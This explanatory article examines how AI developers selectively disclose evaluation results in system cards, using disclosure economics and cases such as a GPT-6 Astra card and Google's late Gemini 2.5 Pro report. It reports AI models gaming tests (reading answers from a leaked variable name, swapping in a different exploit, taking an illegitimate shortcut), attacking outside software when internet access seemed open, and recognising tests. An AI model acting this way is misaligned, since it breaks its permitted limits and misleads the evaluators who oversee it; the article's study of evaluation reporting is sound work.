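# Selective disclosure of evaluation results in AI system cards

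## What system cards report and how they are made

A system card is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model reports what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, and what safeguards it has. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies regularly publish one when they release a model. Governments and outside researchers use the cards to judge how dangerous a new model is. The developer runs or arranges most of the tests and writes the card, so it chooses which results appear, in what detail and when. Selective disclosure means reporting only some of the evaluation evidence the developer holds, so that a reader who assumes the card is complete misjudges the risk.

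### Origins

The format dates from 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model should attach a record of one or two pages. The record would list the model's makers, intended uses, data and measured performance, with performance broken down by demographic group and conditions of use. This breakdown was central to the proposal because a good average can hide a group for whom the model fails. The paper's worked examples were one model that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments.

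Developers of large general-purpose models later came to prefer the name "system card", which OpenAI used for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. The newer name covers the model together with the filters, monitoring and access rules around it, but usage is loose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, treats "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as names for one kind of report. The correction log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

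The systems these reports describe have become much more general. Testers can list in advance most of the ways a smile detector might fail, because it does only one thing. They cannot do this for a model that writes code, answers questions about virology and operates a computer, so whoever writes its card has to choose what to test and what to report. The documents have grown as a result, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than seventy figures.

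### Inside a current card

The Astra card came out on 3 September 2026. It opens with a seven-point summary and a short note on training data. It then covers harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse), medical answers, factual errors, alignment and, finally, the dangerous capabilities that determine which protections the model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed on 17 November, has many of the same sections.

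Some scores for general ability appear outside the system card. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI repeats the 100% in the card but adds that it may be inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, already public flaw and exploited that. Anthropic puts its capability results in the card itself, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5.

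The section on dangerous capabilities follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published policy on what the company will test and how it will respond to the results. The policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. Anthropic, which uses its own scale, judged in its *System Card* (2026) for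 Claude Opus 5.5 that the model has the abilities labeled CB-1, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but lacks those labeled CB-2, which concern novel ones.

Evidence for such judgements comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, whose results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. In one of OpenAI's cyber trials, Astra had to break into a widely used browser. It worked inside a scaffold, software that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The supervising experts could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. A test limited to a single reply without tools would not have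 revealed this ability. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a "lower bound" on what the model could do. The outside firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The successes against a hardened browser and operating system come from OpenAI's in-house trials, and the company withholds the names of those products.

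Safeguards are measures to keep a model's capabilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers to scan and block conversations, banning accounts, and limiting who gets access. The same model can be sold with more or fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms, and the form for general use has extra restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. Four private organisations red-teamed Astra's safeguards for OpenAI and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

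Alignment tests check whether a model stays within what its users and developers permit when it has a chance to overstep. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises that included an illegitimate shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran similar tests using simulated exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. OpenAI published both findings, though the first alone would have made the model look considerably better.

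### One test, from plan to publication

One of OpenAI's biological tests, Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical laboratory know-how that people get from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. OpenAI wrote it with the firm Gryphon Scientific and has kept the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

At the planning stage the developer decides which tests to use, and readers won't know that a test was dropped unless the developer says so. OpenAI kept this test for Astra but is considering retiring it because it may be saturated, meaning that scores are now so high that it may no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI retired two tests of biological design and reported their results for the last time. In one of them, interim versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers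 from a variable name containing "single_true" that the test's builders had left in the environment. The developer also sets the pass mark at the planning stage. For the test that OpenAI may retire, the mark is 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is used. OpenAI set preliminary marks for three new design tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult.

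Running a test requires choosing the version of the model, the safeguards in force and the tools. Astra had its refusal training in place during this test and declined many of the questions. For tests at the Critical level, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse in the same way. That version does not always score higher. On a protein-function test it scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40, and OpenAI put the higher figure in its table. Some tests are never run. The UK institute, for example, could not complete its work on how well monitors can follow Astra while it acts as an agent, and it noted that its testing time was limited.

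Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat the questions and combine the results. A model that solves each task on 30% of independent attempts scores about 30% if testers average the attempts, but about 76% if they count a task as solved when at least one of four attempts succeeds (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76). OpenAI labels the tacit-knowledge test "cons@32", meaning that it grades the model's most common answer in 32 attempts. The three companion tests use the average success rate of single attempts, and some cyber benchmarks use the best of several attempts.

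Scoring made the largest difference in this case. Astra's raw score was 63.33%, which corresponds to 38 questions out of 60 and falls well short of the mark. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, on the cautious assumption that the model knew and would not tell, the score is 90.00%, or 54 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its own scores altogether. Applied here, that method would give about 86% (38 of the 44 questions answered). OpenAI reports the raw and the adjusted score for all four tests that bear on its High threshold in biology:

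| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal troubleshooting virology | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra clears three of the four marks on adjusted scores and two on raw scores. OpenAI relied on the adjusted scores and treats the model as High as a precaution, but says laboratory studies with human participants could change that conclusion. The marks are only "indicative", so people still have to weigh them alongside red-teaming and outside tests. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group does this. For its April 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that the group had reviewed the results and found that neither reached the High threshold in any area.

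Outsiders often dispute this step. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each new card at length, complains that Anthropic has not made clear how much higher its biological test results would have had to be to cross the next threshold. He also rejects the company's decision on one threshold for automated research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two close enough in ability for the comparison to hold. In September, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained twofold acceleration as a reason for its judgement on Opus 5.5, so a modest change in how the speed-up is measured could reverse the finding.

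System cards can leave out details from the reports they summarize. OpenAI calls its chapter on safeguards a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that might help attackers. The internal report informed the decision to launch, so the people who made that decision had more information than the public does. System cards can also condense outside testers' findings. The o3 card includes what it labels as OpenAI's summary of METR's findings and refers readers to METR's full report.

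For Astra's tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI printed both scores and explained the gap. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that it added to the card in an appendix on 22 September, the table gives only one score each, 79.2% and 69.2%, and doesn't label how refusals were treated. If 79.2% is the raw score, adjusting for a single refused question would put Sol above the 80% mark. This would not change Sol's classification, because OpenAI already treats both models as High.

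Developers sometimes revise system cards after publishing them. On 9 September OpenAI removed a chart from the alignment section "to reduce confusion", and on 22 September it revised Astra's scores on a set of medical questions after finding that it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI noted the revised scores in its log but did not give the old ones. In its log for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave both the old and new scores for a benchmark result that changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. In a more substantial edit recorded in the same log, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain level to one about "all future frontier models", which it says matches the wording of its original promise.

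### Who relies on the cards and who controls them

Threshold decisions determine how a company releases a model. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was at CB-1 and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on its Fable models. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and third parties need the published evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and to prepare for what later models may be able to do. They think this matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer often cannot undo such a release. Commentators also read the cards closely. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi praised OpenAI for stating plainly that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement, but doubted that the added protections would be enough.

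Few of these readers can check what they read. Many of the test questions are private, and the tested versions of the model often stay inside the company. Much of the testing also still takes place in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Companies have publicly promised what they will report, and some laws now require reports, but the developer still writes the card. Omissions can be accidental. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely.

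Independent testers depend on the developer for access. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. At the highest effort setting, Astra expressed awareness that it was being tested in 50.6% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were weak evidence either way. Apollo could not compare Astra's test awareness with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, because it had no access to that model's reasoning.

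## What counts as selective disclosure, and what a reader can infer from silence

Every system card leaves things out, so an omission by itself proves little. It becomes selective disclosure when the developer leaves out some of its evaluation evidence about the model, and seeing that evidence would change a reasonable reader's conclusion about the risk. The conclusion might concern whether the model reaches a capability threshold, how well its safeguards hold, or how confident anyone should be.

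Evidence here includes more than scores. A success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the developer counts, so a developer that reports the rate without the number of attempts has left out something the reader needs. The reasonable reader studies the whole card, including the footnotes, and assumes it is complete except where the developer says otherwise. The definition does not depend on the developer's intentions, because readers cannot observe them and an accidental omission misleads people just as much as a deliberate one.

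A developer that never ran a test has no result to withhold, so it has not disclosed selectively. Its readers may be just as badly informed, but the remedy is to run the test rather than to publish existing results. Weak testing also falls outside the definition. If a developer gives a model one attempt at each hacking task, without tools, and publishes every low score, the fault lies in the experiment. If it also ran the tasks with tools but published only the scores without them, it disclosed selectively. McCaslin and colleagues make the same distinction in their reporting standard, which covers how well a developer reports its tests but not how good the tests are. They also criticise companies that report only results from models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. This is selective disclosure if the company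 is withholding results without safeguards, and weak testing if it never ran those tests.

Selective disclosure differs from fabrication in that every statement made can be true. In one of the corporate precedents that McCaslin and colleagues collect, Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests and data for its diesel cars, which is close to fabrication. In another, Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, which is closer to selective disclosure.

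Openly declared redaction differs from selective disclosure because the reader knows about the gap. OpenAI calls its chapter on Astra's safeguards a public summary of a longer internal report, so a reader can allow for the missing detail. The declaration has to be specific to be useful. If a line at the end of a long card says only that some results are missing for security reasons, the reader can't tell which conclusion to hold less firmly. Summarising a thousand red-team conversations in one paragraph is also harmless if someone who read them all would come away with the same view of the risk.

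### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer plans a test of 200 hacking tasks and abandons it after 80. Whether it can fairly leave the test out depends on why it stopped and what the 80 tasks showed. If the test environment was broken, so that no model could have succeeded, the partial score is uninformative and omitting it misleads nobody. If the model had already solved 50 of the 80, the developer has strong evidence of hacking ability even though the test is unfinished. The worst case is stopping because the early results look bad, since the results then determine whether the test is completed. Usually the reason will be more ordinary, such as a lack of time. One sentence on what the developer began, how far it got and why it stopped would be enough in all of these cases. The UK AI Security Institute's note that it could not complete its work on monitoring Astra is an example.

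A saturated benchmark is a harder case, because the developer has a good reason to drop it even though the score is still evidence. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. A saturated test can no longer rule the capability out, but a very high score still helps to rule it in. Suppose a developer replaces a virology test on which its model scores 97% with a harder one on which the model scores 20%. Someone who reads only the new card sees a low number where the previous card had a high one. This is selective disclosure if the developer says nothing about the change, but not if it announces the retirement and gives the final score, as OpenAI did for two tests of biological design. Dropping a saturated test of good behaviour, such as refusing openly harmful requests, matters much less, because the missing score would only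 have reassured people.

Developers also find faults during training and correct them before release. An earlier bad result may still apply to the released model, depending on what the correction changed. If an interim version explained how to make a pathogen and the team then trained it to refuse, the model may well still have the knowledge, and a jailbreak could bring it out, so the earlier result is still evidence of what the model can do. If an interim version deceived its supervisors in a test and the team trained it on similar situations until it passed, the pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have learned to recognise the test. In both cases the reader needs the bad result as well as the good one. The developer can more safely omit a bad result caused by something it has since removed altogether, such as a tool that gave the model access to files by mistake.

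In the last case, a developer finds that its model gives substantial help with a nerve agent, tells a government agency, and publishes a card without the finding. The agency is informed but the public is misled, so one has to apply the definition to each audience separately. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as an AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. Such a statement makes the omission a declared redaction. Without one, the developer has disclosed selectively to the public, even if it had excellent reasons, because a justified omission can still mislead. The statement also has to convey the main conclusion, such as that the model crossed a threshold, but it can leave out details like the synthesis route.

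### The argument that silence reveals bad news

Selective disclosure would matter little if readers could work out what a developer had left out, and a well-known argument in economics implies that they can. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he puts no label on the box, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take a label of "at least six" to mean exactly six. A seller who foresees this gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number.

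Economists call this process unravelling, because the silent group shrinks from the top down. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, employers assume that a silent student has 2.9, the average of everyone below 3.8. Students with grades between 2.9 and 3.8 are then better off revealing theirs. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal their grades too. The average of the silent group is always below its highest grade, so students near the top of the group keep gaining by disclosing until only those with a 2.0 are left.

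Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The salesman could always show the full data, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases if they are never too low in others. The buyer's estimate must therefore equal the full-data estimate in every case, and the report conceals nothing that would change it. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

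If this held for system cards, a developer that left out a bad virology score would gain nothing, since readers would assume the worst possible score. Developers would therefore publish their scores without a law or standard requiring them to.

### Where the premises fail for system cards

Grossman's result about the apple seller covers only claims that a buyer can verify after the sale at negligible cost, and it assumes that sellers do not lie. Readers of a system card cannot check its claims this way. McCaslin and colleagues note that because so much of the testing is private, even a highly detailed report may not allow others to replicate the results. This matters more for good results than for bad ones. A developer has little motive to invent a damaging number, so readers can usually believe one. But a low score on a dangerous-capability test may reflect either a safe model or poor elicitation,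 and outsiders often cannot tell which. A developer whose model really is safe then struggles to set itself apart by publishing, so the unravelling, which starts with the best results being disclosed, does not begin.

Grossman argues that when buyers cannot check a seller's statements, the seller can instead prove quality by offering a warranty that pays out if the product fails. This works for a car that breaks down, but it would work badly for an AI model that helped someone plan an attack, because such attacks may be rare and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

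The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests treating the number of data items as random and impossible to verify, but does not pursue the idea. Readers of system cards are in that position, because they can see the tests a card lists but cannot count the tests, interim versions and repeat runs it leaves out. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and its holder cannot prove that there is no more. In its setup, someone with a long trading record that contains many low returns can pass it off as a shorter one. A developer does much the same when it runs a test on five interim versions and reports the results for two.

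Unravelling also depends on readers treating silence as bad news and acting on it. Evidence from open-weight models suggests that many do not. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all the models had a card, and about three quarters of them had safety-specific fields. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards said about safety and governance, which varied with the developer instead. The measure counts keywords, so a vague disclaimer scores as well as a careful test, and downloads are only a rough sign of approval. Still, if users avoided models whose cards said little about safety and governance, one would expect those models to have fewer downloads,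 and they did not.

Milgrom's model of a salesman and a buyer has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman gives only useless ones. Milgrom sets it aside as unnatural because a buyer would not ignore precise information that bears on his purchase. But a company choosing a coding assistant may have good reason to ignore its virology score, since most of the harm from a pathogen would fall on other people. The governments and researchers who do care about the score are seldom the customers the developer is trying to attract.

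In a variant of Milgrom's game, the buyer can absorb only *k* of the salesman's *N* observations. This game has an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable observations, and the buyer, expecting this, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A busy official who reads only the summary at the front of a card should arguably make the same assumption about the results the summary omits.

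Finally, disclosure must cost little. In the version with costs that Smith attributes to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, a seller discloses a result only if it is good enough to cover a cost *c*. If results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), those below a cutoff *T* average *T*/2. A seller at the cutoff does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2 and *T* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 would keep the worst 20% of results hidden, and a cost of 0.5 would hide them all. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves, however, that full disclosure remains possible if the cost never exceeds the value implied by the worst information, although outcomes with partial disclosure may also exist. In the example above, the worst result is worth 0, so any cost leaves some results hidden.

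A developer that has already run a test can add the score to a card of several hundred pages with very little effort. Explaining the score takes staff time shortly before a launch, and some biological details could help an attacker. These concerns explain missing methods and protocols better than they explain missing scores. Gaps in what readers know and in how they react weaken the argument more than these concerns do.

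### When readers do not know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988, is that investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot credibly prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors cannot be sure whether the silence means bad news or no news.

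The same reasoning applies to a developer and a single safety test. Suppose the result *x* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest. The developer has a result with probability *p*; otherwise it never ran the test, or the test produced no usable result. It wants readers to think the model is as safe as possible, and it may stay silent but may not lie. Readers know *p* and interpret silence rationally.

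Let *t* be the safety level that readers assume when the card is silent. A developer whose result is above *t* does better by publishing, and one whose result is below *t* does better by saying nothing, so *t* is also the cutoff for disclosure. Readers meet silence in two situations:

- The developer has no result. This happens with probability 1 − *p*, and the model's average safety is then ½.
- The developer has a result below *t* and withholds it. This happens with probability *pt*, and the average result is then *t*/2.

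Weighting the two averages by their probabilities gives what readers should assume, which must equal *t*:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) · ½ + *pt* · *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

Its positive solution is *t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] / *p*. To simplify, write *s* for √(1 − *p*), so that *p* = 1 − *s*² = (1 − *s*)(1 + *s*). The numerator is *s* − *s*² = *s*(1 − *s*), the factor 1 − *s* cancels, and what remains is

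*t* = *s*/(1 + *s*) = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, gives a condition for any distribution of results, which reduces to the same quadratic when results are evenly spread. (Jiang and Smith both use *p* for the chance that the manager has no information, the reverse of the usage here.)

By the same algebra, the chance that the card is silent is (1 − *p*) + *pt*, which simplifies to *s*. The share of silent cards that conceal a result is therefore 1 − *s*.

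| Chance that the developer holds a result (*p*) | Results withheld | Chance of silence | Share of silences that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.80 | worst 31% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.95 | worst 18% | 22% | 78% |
| 0.99 | worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

In the row for 0.80, readers who find no result assume a safety level of about 0.31. A developer with a result of 0.25 therefore looks safer than it is if it stays silent, while one that never ran the test looks worse than the average of 0.5 that it deserves. Readers' uncertainty about whether a result exists helps developers with bad results at the expense of those with none.

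As readers become more certain that a result exists, developers can hide less, and any remaining silence becomes more suspicious. But the share of results hidden falls more slowly than readers' doubt that a result exists. When that doubt drops from 5% to 1%, the hidden share only halves, from 18% to 9%. The results that stay hidden are the worst ones, which matter most for severe harm.

Listing exactly which tests the developer ran is more effective than raising *p* a little. For each test on the list, *p* becomes 1, the cutoff falls to 0, and readers can infer the worst result if the developer doesn't report the outcome. For a test that the developer did not run, silence counts against it only for not having looked. The list need not contain any scores, so it can be short and reveals little to an attacker. This is the main theoretical case for evaluation registers, in which developers record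 their planned tests in advance.

Readers already have some partial substitutes for such a list. If a developer reported a test in its last four cards, readers can be nearly certain that it ran the test again, and a missing result is conspicuous. A developer can much more easily hide the result of a new in-house test that outsiders don't know about. Similarly, Smith thinks that for companies, the cost of disclosure is a likelier reason for silence when managers obviously have the information, while Dye's setup suits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at unknown times. By that reasoning, a missing score on a long-established benchmark needs a different explanation from a missing result on a test that nobody expected.

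### Limits of the calculation

The percentages come from the assumption that results are evenly spread between 0 and 1. They do not estimate how much any company hides. Some conclusions survive other distributions. Smith proves that the cutoff always lies below the average result, so a developer always publishes a result better than readers expected before they saw the card. If results follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the chance of disclosure does not depend on the average or the spread, but the cutoff does. The cutoff also changes with the range of results readers expect. If they believe that one developer's results lie between 0.5 and 1, with the same *p* of 0.80, that developer withholds anything below about 0.65. It would withhold a result of 0.6, which a developer with the original range of 0 to 1 would publish. A good reputation raises what readers assume from silence, and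 so lets a developer withhold results that others would publish.

A more serious gap is that *p* is fixed, when in practice the developer decides whether to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms learn more about their products' risks when they may keep quiet about bad findings, because having to reveal what they know gives them a reason to learn less. Society can be better off with voluntary disclosure as a result. Similarly, a public list of completed tests would discourage AI developers from running tests they expect to go badly, unless something else required them to. Polinsky and Shavell find that the difference between mandatory and voluntary disclosure disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, and is then indifferent to revealing what it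 knows about risk.

Developers also choose what kind of test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose both the test and whether to disclose its result, and concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. A card that reports only that a model stayed below a threshold gives a pass/fail result without showing how close the model came. Unlike Dye's developer, which has just one score to publish or withhold, a real developer can also choose which version, metric or run to present, and still report it truthfully.

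The developer in Dye's model cares only about the impression it makes today, but real companies have other motives. According to Smith, managers often disclose bad news, and Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found in 2020 that standard models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often they do. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or may fear lawsuits. OpenAI, for example, published the UK institute's finding about Astra's simulated attacks on outside software projects, a finding that a developer concerned only with appearances would have left out.

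Litigation risk also affects what a reader can infer from silence. Marinovic and Varas study managers who risk being sued if they withhold negative information, and cite GlaxoSmithKline, which concealed two internal studies connected with its diabetes drug Avandia. If readers believe that a developer would face heavy damages for hiding a bad result, they can reasonably be less suspicious when they see none, though this depends on how likely the omission is to be discovered. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, models a seller who owes damages if buyers later discover that he withheld an estimate of the asset's value, and finds that disclosure responds to the severity of the penalty in surprising ways.

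The calculation also leaves out time. Jiang points out that as an earnings announcement approaches, investors become surer that managers know the figures, so managers become more likely to release bad news early. A launch date has a similar effect. Readers may accept that a developer has no results for a model still in training, but they have much less reason to believe this once the developer is selling the model.

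## Releases with a late or missing safety report

A developer omits evidence by timing when it lets people outside the company use a model before publishing the safety results it holds. The report may follow within weeks or never appear. On release day, outsiders cannot tell which will happen, or whether the developer has run the tests at all. Silence becomes harder to excuse as a launch approaches, but companies and their critics often disagree about when a launch has happened.

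Most new models are introduced in stages. Staff often use a model first, and METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research concerned an internal model of this kind. The developer may then give access to selected customers, or to everyone in an "experimental" or "preview" version, before declaring the model generally available, which means that it regards the product as finished. A company can treat any of these steps as the release, and the later the step, the later its safety report is due. If the report waits for general availability, it may never be due, because some models don't reach that step. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a web page listing the company's cards, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". It is similarly unclear what counts as the release when a company sells a stronger setting of an existing model, as OpenAI does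 with its Pro models.

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from an experimental model as easily as from a finished one. For misuse risks, a report's lateness should therefore be counted from the day any member of the public can use the model. Limited access calls for more judgement. A trial with fifty vetted customers exposes few people to harm, while a paid tier may be open to anyone who can pay. Internal use carries other risks, such as theft of the model or damage to the company's own systems.

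### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the results of adversarial tests, the model's significant limitations and its effects on society. A company may hold back results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

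Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments cover only frontier models. The commitments define these as models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and give GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" refers to July 2023, almost every major model since then is covered. If the frontier moves as new models come out, a company has to publish a report only when its model is more powerful than everything already on the market.

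Companies made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which some press accounts wrongly date to February. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral but not DeepSeek. The signatories promise to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promise to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The commitments' definition of "frontier" includes models that match the most advanced ones without surpassing them.

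In paragraph VII, companies also promise to be open with the public about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. They need not name every tester, but a company that will not say whether a government tested its model has not met this requirement.

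Neither document sets a deadline, so a report published two years after release would satisfy the literal wording of both. That can hardly be the intent, since people need the report while they are deciding whether and how to use the model, but the lack of a deadline gives a late company an arguable defence.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said that it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had carried out development and assurance evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it had still not appeared. Google did not answer their question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the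 model.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a fuller explanation, which TIME later recounted. She said an experimental release lets Google put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when the company publishes a card on the tests it has already done. But a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, and by the following week it was also selling access to a "preview" version. The Decoder reported that the experimental version, still available in the Gemini chat service, should perform as well as the preview.

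Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, and has seven numbered pages. It gives detailed benchmark scores but only five automated measures of safety and conduct, each expressed as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content rules in text conversations fell by 3.6 percentage points, but without the starting rate, readers cannot tell how often the new model breaks the rules. The card mentions no outside testers and contains no results on dangerous capabilities, though it says a report on them is "coming soon".

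Google added those results on 28 April, 34 days after the release, in a 17-page version that also mentioned unnamed outside testers. It revised the card again on 9 May. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached none of the company's capability thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels. The model did reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early warning. At the critical level, a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 4 of 12 hard hacking challenges and 11 of 28 medium ones. Google said it was responding to the alert by testing more often and speeding up work on its safeguards.

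A much longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, followed in June. It gives a score of 6 out of 12 on hard hacking challenges, apparently from the same benchmark, and says that revisions over the next few months might reach the critical level. It also describes the outside testing at some length. Independent groups, which it does not name, had several weeks with the 6 May preview version and wrote their own reports.

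In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the letter demanded that Google define deployment as the moment when the public gains access, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the governments and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests. The text published by PauseAI (2025) argues that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" does not release Google from its safety obligations.

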